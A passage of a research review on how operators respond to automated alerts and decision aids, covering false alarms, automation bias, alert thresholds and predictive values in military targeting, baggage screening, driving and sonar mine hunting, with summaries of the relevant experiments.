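*Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (Rice and McCarley, 2011) found the same one-sided pattern. The pattern weakened when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages, which supports the idea that false alarms do more harm because they are more noticeable. But in Rice's earlier experiment (2009), where people searched aerial photographs for weapons with help from an imperfect aid, both kinds of error reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms mainly reduced compliance, and misses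 mainly reduced reliance.

A simulated baggage-screening experiment, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, produced an even weaker result. Participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but the experiment found no general difference between the effects of the two errors on response time or accuracy. Miss-prone aids also have drawbacks. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared four of them, with reliabilities from about 69% to 94%. All four helped people monitor a process, but those with the least reliable aid had to pay more attention to it and did relatively worse at another task.

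In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) offer a different explanation, that reliance is simply the more fragile of the two. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid gave an answer, and students could take a second look before deciding. A correct decision earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a second look deducted 2, so looking again was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers told half of the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

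In the cancer version, students with a false-alarm-prone aid often paid to re-check both its "target" and its "no target" answers. In the tissue version, students with such an aid re-checked less than any other group. Other students had an aid whose "target" and "no target" answers were each correct 80% of the time, yet they re-checked "no target" more often. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are particularly unwilling to miss something important. If so, operators who doubt a system for any reason may first respond by checking more when it gives no alarm.

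Together, the experiments make it unlikely that compliance and reliance are fully independent, but they do not show that false alarms always do more harm than misses. Dixon and colleagues add that their one-sided result cannot rule out a single process behind both. The numbers also do not carry over directly to targeting, because threats were present in half of the trials and 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were correct, more than 20 times the figure for the airbase. Designers should not readily assume that a low threshold will free a crew's attention, even if the system is almost always right when it gives no alarm.

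### When operators can check the alarm

Operators who can look at the evidence behind an alarm can check it instead of simply following or ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments, with a total of 256 participants, to test how much being able to check affects how operators respond. Participants used an alarm system in a quality-control task while also doing other work. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct.

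In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most students settled on one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could inspect the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. In experiments that allow such checks, people check most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them.

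Manzey and colleagues describe operators as responding to an alarm in two stages. Operators first use what they know of the system to decide whether to follow the alarm, ignore it or look further. If they look further, they then decide based on what they find. An operator who ignores an alarm at the first stage learns nothing about the object that triggered it.

Professional airport screeners can check each alarm against the X-ray image in front of them, yet they provide some of the clearest evidence of the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on simulated cabin baggage with automated explosives detection. The study varied the detector's accuracy, its d′ and the share of its alarms that were correct. Compliance fell as that share fell. When the detector had a false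 alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets.

The result probably differs from the laboratory one because Manzey's participants could look up whether an alarm was valid, while a screener's check may not show this. A screener who looks at a well-hidden explosive may see an ordinary bag, and then has two apparent reasons to dismiss the alarm, because the detector is often wrong and the image looks harmless. Hügli and colleagues found that detectors with a higher d′ helped a great deal where screeners did poorly on their own, but little where they already did well. So the screeners were ignoring alarms on the kind of target where they most needed help.

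Overconfidence may make this worse. In their 2019 experiment on compliance and reliance, Wiczorek and Meyer gave half of their 80 students an aid that was better than they were at telling faulty products from good ones. Its red and green cues were each correct 90% of the time, but the students still used it too little. They were about as confident in their own decisions as in the aid, which their results did not justify. An operator can therefore disregard good alerts even when false alarms are uncommon.

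The same problem could arise at the airbase. If the crew checks an alert by looking at the same radar track the software used to calculate its score, they may be no better than the software at recognising a drone that flies like a light aircraft. A camera or a radio call to the pilot would give them information that the radar track doesn't contain.

### What a check costs

Checking alarms also has to fit in with the operator's other work. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made each check more laborious, and participants still responded to far more alarms than when they could not check them. In the fourth, they gave participants an additional task, which affected the benefit of being able to check. The extra effort per check seems to have mattered less than the amount of other work.

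Low thresholds create both kinds of burden. At the airbase, each check takes only a minute, but together the checks take 61 hours. Drnec and colleagues also describe users of systems prone to false alarms spending critical time and attention verifying alarms before choosing a response. A test that gives operators a few alerts and no other work would make their checking look much more dependable than it is on a busy shift.

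Operators also differ in how they cope with the load. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation and Individual Differences on Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* (2009), Chen and Terrence had participants act as both a vehicle's gunner and its robot operator while handling communications, with a target-recognition aid for the gunnery. An aid prone to false alarms was more harmful than one prone to misses for participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, but the reverse was true for those who rated themselves poor at it. A plausible explanation is that the first group stopped using the aid once its false alarms annoyed them, while the second relied on it and did worse when it missed targets. The finding counts against any general rule that one kind of error is worse than the other.

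Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found a related split among 130 people who watched for human figures in drone photographs. The participants also had a joystick task and could see only one display at a time. Switching between displays took half a second each way, so checking an alert took time away from the joystick task. The detector's sensitivity (d′) and alert threshold were the same for everyone, but the number of sites with a threat ranged from 10 to 50 in 100. The share of correct alerts therefore ranged from 18% to 67%.

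Chung and Yang identified three types of people from the trust ratings participants gave after each trial. Some adjusted their trust steadily as evidence came in, some swung widely between high and low trust, and some trusted the detector very little throughout. This last group, the "disbelievers", were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Checking is useful when only 18% of alerts are correct, but a busier operator with the same low trust could skip the alert altogether. How carefully a crew examines an alert may depend on who is on duty, and average experimental results don't show this.

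### When a false alarm looks reasonable

Some experienced operators keep responding properly despite many false alarms. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied records of nearly 500 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding to them late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

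These controllers had an independent picture of the traffic and the skill to interpret it, so the alert was seldom their first sign of trouble. False alerts of this kind are also often easy to understand. Two aircraft may really be converging, but the controller may know that one is about to level off. The records come from ordinary work, so they are more realistic than a laboratory task, but they don't show which of the controllers' advantages protected them. The alerts were also right more than half the time.

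Researchers who study driving distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones. An alarm is unnecessary if no danger follows but the driver can see a plausible reason for it, such as a pedestrian who steps towards the kerb and stops. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite several studies in which unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than false ones did, and drivers had a higher opinion of the systems that produced them. The same alarm can be either, depending on what the driver notices and what they know about the system.

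Song and Wolfe's own results are harder to interpret. They showed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to spot hazards as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard, so no warning could be false. Early warning beeps sped up responses by roughly 400 milliseconds. In the second experiment, with 48 drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard. The warnings were 80% correct for one group of drivers and 50% correct for the other.

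The warnings now measurably helped neither group find hazards. The response times were about 12 times as likely if the warnings had no effect as if they had one, and the accuracy scores were about 19 times as likely. Ignoring the less reliable warnings was sensible, because half of the videos contained a hazard anyway and a beep added no information. The more reliable warnings did add information, but the drivers who heard them benefited no more than the others. In the airport study, by contrast, compliance fell step by step as the share of correct alarms fell.

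Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion of alarms that are false. Each of their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, while the simulator studies that found steady compliance used eight or fewer. If operators stop responding after a certain number, the airbase crew would soon reach it, with about 38 false alarms for every drone. But the experiment cannot establish such a limit, because hazards were also less common than in the first experiment, and the drivers found about 93% of them without much need for help, so warnings could add little.

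Plausibility could also help explain why these drivers differed from those in simulators. Each video was a separate trial that ended with feedback, so a driver knew at once that a warning had been wrong. On a continuous simulated road, a driver could suppose that the system had detected a real hazard that came to nothing. A military crew may see both obvious and plausible false alarms. Alerts about empty sky look like faults, and after a few dozen the crew may stop checking them. A false alarm about a light aircraft flying low and straight towards the base is easier to forgive, but it is also the kind that a crew is most likely to mistake for an attack.

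## Why operators accept alerts they should check

Some crews stop answering alerts, while others make the opposite mistake and act on an alert as if it were proof of what the object is. This second tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation. A low threshold leaves few chances for errors of omission because the system misses little, but at the airbase it would create thousands of chances for errors of commission.

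Operators are sometimes right to accept a machine's output without checking it. The U.S. Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). An alert from a system with a low threshold deserves much less trust, because its designers expected most alerts to be wrong.

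### Looking where the cue points

An alert often shows operators where to look. This speeds up their search, but it can also make them examine the flagged object less carefully and neglect everything else.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 56 students. Each wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view, and sat facing 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks. The headset showed a target for five seconds, and the student then had to find it in the room. Depending on the trial, the student had an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked its position, a picture of the target that stayed in view, or no help. For half of the students, the help was wrong in 17% of trials. In those trials, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map indicated a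 similar object. The researchers had warned these students that the help might be wrong, and they could answer that the target was absent.

When the arrow was right, students chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with about 65% without help, and they were about ten seconds faster. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 13% of the time. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% when it was right to 43% when it was wrong. Noticing that a target is absent is difficult with either kind of help, so the arrow itself probably accounts for much of the difference. It let students skip the comparison of objects that the picture required. Students took longer when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that some hesitated before choosing the object anyway. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

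Soldiers show the effect too. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. A headset arrow helped them more than a hand-held display when the cue was right, and misled them more when it marked something harmless. The arrow also made them less likely to notice other dangerous targets that had no cue, which is called attentional tunnelling. Gardony, Okano and colleagues, who study target-recognition displays for the U.S. Army, report that earlier research found people were drawn about as strongly to the marks that diagnostic software adds to medical images.

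A false alarm at the airbase could therefore do harm in two ways. The crew might mistake the light aircraft for a drone, and while watching it, they might overlook one of the five drones that the software misses at the 95% setting.

### Giving up a judgement already made

People also defer to a system after they have looked at the evidence and reached their own conclusion. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) showed this in two experiments presented as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether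 to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was in fact random, and it disagreed half the time. The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with a robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The second was online and used three virtual robots.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
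| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Plain software could probably have a similar influence.

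Participants' confidence in their own answer mattered much more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. Those who gave way were no more confident after switching to the robot's answer, so they had accepted it while still doubting it. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though they had seen no evidence that it was.

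Deferring to the robot was partly reasonable, because someone who barely saw an image has good reason to consider a second opinion. If the robot had been more accurate than the participants, deferring to it would have helped them. But nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They resisted the robot somewhat more when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which would offer some protection against false alarms. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real targeting procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with military staff.

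People may be more sceptical when the question is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions by military personnel, found that participants often doubted a robot adviser's grasp of right and wrong, and that none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. However, these were the participants' own accounts, and people can follow a system more than they realise or admit. They may also find it easier to doubt a machine's morals than its ability to recognise a vehicle.

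### Self-doubt and time pressure

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment that helps explain who defers to a recommendation. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

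People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for people with perfect practice scores. Practice scores are a rough measure of self-confidence, but the result is consistent with what Holbrook and colleagues found when they asked about confidence directly.

People who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course could make some operators more likely to accept bad alerts.

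Changing an answer can correct a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of the changes that affected accuracy for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped them choose when to follow the advice. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than a coin toss, so they had good reason to doubt their own judgment.

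People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. In the harder rounds they had less time, but they also saw less of the aircraft, and these rounds came last, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. In practice, a crew with less time often sees less of the object too. Wartime reports, some of them disputed, describe reviewers approving targets within seconds.

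Having other tasks to do can create the same pressure as a deadline. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. In one experiment it describes, people with several tasks monitored a consistently reliable system least well. When they had only the system to watch, its reliability made no difference to how well they monitored it. Two other groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. People can have a display in front of them and still attend to something else. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, so experience alone does not ensure that an operator will keep checking.

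### Treating a detection as an identification

Some alerts suggest more than their designers intended. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested 28 soldiers on simulated human targets, by day and at night. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes the Canadian military's simulator for such experiments. Screens surround a soldier who looks through a rifle sight, and yellow boxes appear around some of the targets. A box means only that the software has detected a target, not that the target is an enemy.

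Reiner and colleagues tested one version of the software that was more likely to detect enemies, one that was more likely to detect friendly soldiers, and one that treated both alike. The boxes helped soldiers find targets, especially at night, and soldiers were better at telling friend from foe when a target had a box. But the boxes also affected how much evidence soldiers needed before calling a target hostile, and this varied with the software's bias.

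Treating a box as evidence of identity can make sense. If software marks 80% of enemies and 40% of friendly soldiers, a box doubles the odds that the target is an enemy. When half of the people in the scene are enemies, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. The soldiers in the experiment did use the boxes as evidence of identity, adjusting in the right direction but by less than the ideal amount, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta".

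The meaning of a box depends on a setting the soldier may not know. If engineers lower the threshold so that the software marks 95% of enemies and 90% of friendly soldiers, a box raises the odds that a person is an enemy by only about 6%. The box looks the same as before, so a soldier who learned to associate boxes with enemies under the old setting could shoot a friendly soldier out of habit.

The wording of an alert may also encourage people to treat it as a finding. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which a software agent either told participants what it "thinks" a target is or said it had "marked" the target as friendly or hostile. Participants distrusted the agent most when it gave its opinion as advice. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why, while they may take "marked" at face value. This remains a conjecture because the two versions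 differed in more than wording. It would be easy to test, since designers have to choose some wording for every alert.

### When several people share the decision

People may check less carefully when they assume that somebody else has checked or will check. An analyst might pass on a doubtful alert because an officer has to approve it, and the officer might approve it because the analyst has already seen it. The alert then appears to have been checked twice, although neither person has examined the evidence.

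Suppose two reviewers each detect 90% of the false alarms they examine, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine all 3,580 false alarms at the 95% setting, about 36 get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking, about 358 do. To know which situation it is in, the organisation would have to measure how often the second reviewer disagrees with the first, and even then it would need to know who was right.

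This explanation has less direct experimental support than the others, because participants decided alone in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn. Kahn argues more generally that having a person in the decision process creates a false sense of security. In her view, armed forces can still assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground. Clear responsibility might discourage an officer from relying on the analyst's signature, but it would not give the officer more time or better evidence.

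The organisation can also cause unchecked acceptance directly. If a procedure requires staff to follow software more often than its accuracy warrants, an operator who obeys is not showing automation bias. Whoever wrote the procedure made the mistake, and training the operator to be more sceptical will not correct it.

### What the West Point experiment adds

Most of the people in these experiments were civilians, and trained officers might do better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

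On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the visible features, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

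Stubbornness probably does not fully explain this result. Cadets did change their answers less often overall, and a person who never changes an answer cannot be misled into changing one. But Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 45% of trials.

The 45% figure is probably a poor measure of how much people distrust AI. It is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice, so it would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The researchers probably counted every correct recommendation that did not lead to a switch, including those that agreed with the participant's first answer. The same method of counting may make the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, and the cadets'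 first answers were probably right more often.

The civilians tended to agree that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended to disagree. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, but the description hardly affected the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it protects an operator only if the claim about testing is true, and in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

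Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' results, though they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. Another plausible explanation is that some civilians misunderstood the task or made little effort. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill or effort. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that these differences do not undermine the comparison, because recognising the aircraft requires no technical knowledge. That is a reasonable defence of the task, but it does not show that military training caused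 the difference in results.

The experiment also differed greatly from a shift in an operations room. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and had ten scored rounds. Nobody was tired, had a radio to answer or faced hundreds of alerts. Participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an alert usually reaches an operator first and affects how they look at the object. The study could not measure errors of omission. It provides good evidence that some future officers can resist wrong advice on a short task within their ability, but weak evidence about how they would perform after six hours at the airbase.

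The cadets did better than the civilians, but their error rate would still be too high for a system with a low threshold. If a crew wrongly accepted 8.3% of the 3,580 false alarms, it would treat about 300 harmless aircraft as drones. That is about one in 12, but the 95% setting allows at most one in 360. The rate in real use could be lower, because a crew would soon learn that most alerts were false, or higher, because it would be busy and tired.

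### When false alarms lead to neglect and when to acceptance

Frequent false alarms often make people sceptical, but only if they find out which alerts were false. Drivers in Song and Wolfe's study got feedback after every video and gained no measurable benefit from unreliable warnings. Participants in the drone experiments got no feedback and kept deferring to random advice. In targeting, a crew that checks an alert and sees a light aircraft learns that the system was wrong, but a headquarters that orders a strike without checking may never find out. If the headquarters then records the person killed as an enemy, the false alarm appears to confirm that the system works.

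Operators' confidence in their own view of the object also affects which mistake they make. Airport screeners often dismissed correct alarms when a bag looked ordinary, while Holbrook's participants, who had only a faint memory of an image, often accepted the robot's answer. Poor evidence can therefore lead operators to ignore an alert if it makes a threat look harmless, or to accept one if it leaves them with no firm opinion.

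Heavy workload probably pushes people towards whichever response takes the least effort. At the airbase, an alert that nobody answers has no further effect, so a busy crew will tend to neglect it. If the software instead added each alert to a target list unless somebody removed it, or if approving took one click while rejecting required a written reason, the same crew would tend to let false alarms through. The experiments did not test this directly, but it follows from their results on competing tasks. An organisation therefore cannot tell from workload alone which failure to expect.

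Fear of missing a real threat can lead people either to check an alert or to accept it unchecked. In Wiczorek and Meyer's cancer experiment, people who could pay for a second look often did. A crew under attack may have no time for a second look. If the crew believes the next alert could signal a missile that will kill them, firing may seem safer than waiting, even when most earlier alerts were false.

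The same operator can also go from accepting alerts to ignoring them. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, who studied aids for detecting and identifying soldiers, proposed that some people expect automation to be almost perfect. Merritt and colleagues explain that such people lose more trust than others when they see an error. Later research linked this loss to the belief that a machine works either perfectly or not at all, rather than to high expectations as such. A new operator with this belief might accept the first few alerts without checking, discover that one was badly wrong, and then ignore the rest.

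Different people can make the two mistakes with the same system. The crew that receives all 3,670 alerts sees how often they are wrong and may start to ignore them. An officer further up the chain of command might see only a list of the 20 alerts the crew passed on, with no sign of the thousands of false alarms. The officer has some reason to trust those 20 if the crew checked them carefully, but if the crew chose them in a hurry, the officer is in effect looking at raw alerts without knowing it.

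## What changes when operators are told how the system is tuned

The obvious way to help an officer who sees only 20 alerts is to explain how the system is tuned. In experiments, such explanations have changed how people respond and often raised their trust, but have less often made them better at telling threats from harmless objects. It also matters which figure people are given, because they easily misread the false alarm rate, which developers often have available.

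### Mines in sonar images

Mine hunting at sea has the same trade-off as air defence. Sonar produces far more images of the seabed than an operator can easily study, so software draws a box around anything that looks like a mine, and the operator decides what it is. Missing a mine can mean losing a ship, so navies often prefer software with a low threshold, although they do not publish the settings of systems in service. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study from Dalhousie University and Canada's defence research agency, tested whether it helps to tell operators about the setting.

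The researchers asked 70 students to play a naval commander about to sail through uncharted waters. They inserted synthetic mines into half of the seabed images, matching each mine to the noise in its image. For each image, a student clicked where they saw a mine or on a box marked "NO MINE". After a practice round with feedback, each student worked through two blocks of 50 images without the software and two blocks of 100 with it. Students got no feedback in these blocks.

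The software used a different threshold in each of its two blocks. At the low setting, it put a false box on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. At the high setting, those figures were 24% and 10%. The researchers balanced the errors so that d′ was 2.00 and the software was right on 83% of the images at both settings.

Half of the students used the software without knowing its setting. Before each block, the other half were told that their commander had set the device's sensitivity high or low, how many false alarms to expect, and how the setting would affect the number of mines detected. Everyone had seen examples of the software's errors and knew that its false alarm rate could be adjusted, so the groups differed in what they knew about the current setting.

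The students who did not know the software's setting needed slightly less evidence to report a mine when it was high than when it was low. Knocton and colleagues measured this with the formula for *c* that Wiczorek and Meyer used, in which a lower value means a person needs less evidence before reporting a mine. The uninformed students averaged 1.12 at the low setting and 1.01 at the high one. The informed students averaged 1.12 and 1.09, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the same formula, the software's cut-off fell from 0.20 to −0.29, so the uninformed students' average fell about a fifth as much.

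Mines were equally common in both blocks, so the students had no good reason to report more of them. A similar rise in reports at the airbase could be serious. If a commander lowered the threshold from the neutral setting to the 95% setting during a shift, the crew would see more than twice as many alerts for the same number of drones in the air. A crew that did not know about the new setting might think an attack had begun.

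The informed students' answers may have stayed steady because the students gave each box the weight it deserved. A box multiplied the odds of a mine by 6.5 at the low setting but only by 3.75 at the high one, so a sensible operator would want more support from the image before agreeing with a box at the high setting. The students may instead have paid less attention to the boxes altogether, which would be a worse reason for steady answers. Knocton and colleagues report one response bias for each block, without separating images with a box from images without one, so their result fits both explanations.

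The informed students also reported more trust in the software than the uninformed students did, at both settings. The false alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in either group. The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that false alarms reduced trust among the uninformed students, and then adds that the change in response bias did not affect trust. Only the second statement agrees with the paper's test.

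Knowing the setting did not make the students significantly better at finding mines. Once they had practised, they did at least as well without the software. They judged 70% of the images correctly in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, compared with 81% and 82% with the software at its low and high settings. Their d′ and confidence were also significantly lower at the high setting than in the second unaided block.

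In principle, the students and the software should have done better together. In the simple model with normal curves of equal width, a person who is right 84% of the time and software that is right 83% of the time could together reach about 90% if their mistakes were independent. The informed students showed none of this improvement. Part of the reason may be that they and the software worked from the same image, so an odd-shaped rock could fool both. The students also had no feedback to help them learn which kinds of box to doubt. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to notice the software's errors more readily than the students did.

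### The same boxes where mines are rare

In the experiment, 87% of boxes were correct at the low setting and 79% at the high one. Those figures depend on half the images containing a mine. If only 1% of images contained a mine and the software's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 6% of boxes would be correct at the low setting and 4% at the high one.

In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) recommends this kind of recalculation to managers of American defence and homeland security programmes. Putting threats in half of the test items lets testers see enough threats with fewer items. They can then combine the hit and false alarm rates from the test with an estimate of the base rate in the field, drawn from past records or intelligence.

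| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines with a box, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Mine-free images with a false box, out of 50 | 6 | 12 |
| False alarm rate (share of mine-free images with a false box) | 12% | 24% |
| Share of all images with a false box | 6% | 12% |
| Share of boxes that are false in the experiment | 13% | 21% |
| Share of boxes that are false if 1% of images hold a mine | 94% | 96% |

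Several percentages in the table could loosely be called "the false alarm rate", and two of them were confused in the experiment's script. The informed students were told to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but the software raised them on 24% or 12% of the *mine-free* trials, so a student who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as appeared.

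A student who misread the 24% as the share of boxes that were false would have been almost right, because the true share was 21%. The two figures were close only because half of the images held a mine. If only 1% of images held a mine, the same misreading would lead an operator to believe that 76% of boxes marked a mine, when only 4% did. An experiment with mines in half of its images therefore cannot show how much harm this misreading would do at sea.

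The false alarm rate, which is the percentage of harmless objects that trigger an alert, is easily confused with the percentage of alerts that are false. An operator who sees an alert needs the second figure to judge whether the object is harmless. Cazares calls the hit and false alarm rates the developer's view and the predictive values the operator's view. In her example, a cargo scanner catches 90% of explosives and raises an alarm on only 5% of harmless items, yet 85% of its alarms are false.

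Official documents add to the confusion. Cazares reports that defence and homeland security papers sometimes use "false alarm rate", "probability of false alarm" and even "positive predictive value" interchangeably. She reserves "false alarm rate" for a different quantity, the number of false alarms per hour, per square kilometre or per metre of road.

For some detectors, a count of this kind is the only natural measure. A vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs scans a continuous strip of ground, so engineers must divide the road into sections before they can count the places where it correctly found nothing. The total then depends on whether the sections are ten metres or one centimetre long. Sonar surveys of the seabed have the same problem. If engineers cut a survey into larger images, a larger share of the mine-free images would contain a false box, even with the same software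 and seabed.

Operators can use the number of false alarms per kilometre to plan their work, but they can't judge from it alone how likely a box is to be correct, because that also depends on how common mines are. Suppose the software finds 90% of mines and draws two false boxes per kilometre. About 4% of boxes are correct if there is one mine every ten kilometres, and 31% if there is one every kilometre.

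### Telling soldiers how often "unknown" means an enemy

Other researchers have given people the predictive value directly. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) with a simulated combat identification aid. Such aids help soldiers avoid shooting their own side, using a device on the rifle that queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. When the aid identified someone as friendly, it was always right. It labelled everyone else "unknown", and they could be enemies, neutrals or other friendly soldiers.

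Wang and his co-authors told half of the participants how often the aid's "unknown" label correctly indicated an enemy, and this improved both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. The figure was worth disclosing because the label alone does not show how likely a person is to be an enemy. "Unknown" resembles an alert from a system with a very low threshold, since it covers every enemy and some people who should not be shot.

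The aid's predictive value also changes with the people in the area. Suppose one friendly soldier in ten fails to answer the query and no neutral people are present. If half of the people are enemies, 91% of the "unknowns" are enemies. If one in ten is an enemy, the share falls to 53%. A soldier who memorised the first figure in training would greatly overestimate the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy in the second situation, although the aid works the same way in both.

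How the information was presented also mattered. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the predictive values as a pie chart or a random mesh, in an integrated or a separate display. Du and colleagues report that participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, with the integrated display and with the mesh. The improvement in discrimination is encouraging because the announcement in the mine experiment produced none. However, the study compared ways of showing the information, so it does not establish how much participants gained from having it.

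Results elsewhere are mixed. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) in which people worked with four drones that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who learned how often the drones were right chose better strategies and performed better. But when Fletcher and colleagues (2017) added rings to simulated sonar returns to show how likely each one was to be a target, people became no better overall at telling targets from noise. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants the hit rate of an automated monitor and found no clear benefit, though they could compare their results only with an earlier study. The findings may differ partly because these researchers disclosed different figures.

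### Which figure helps most

Du and colleagues compared the figures directly. Sixty people did much the same joystick and drone-photograph tasks as in Chung and Yang's study, so here too, checking an alert took time away from the joystick. A detector with a low threshold either announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Its d′ was 1.5 in one block of 50 trials and 3 in the other. Threats were present in 30% of trials.

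Each person received one kind of figure, which stayed on the screen throughout. The first group saw the detector's overall accuracy. The second saw its predictive values, meaning how often its alerts and silences were correct. The third saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless scenes in which it stays silent. The researchers made sure everyone could calculate their figure from an example before starting, but did not tell them how common threats were. The table shows the results for the less accurate detector.

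| What participants learned | Figures shown | Alerts reported without checking | Silences accepted without checking | Total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences correct | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
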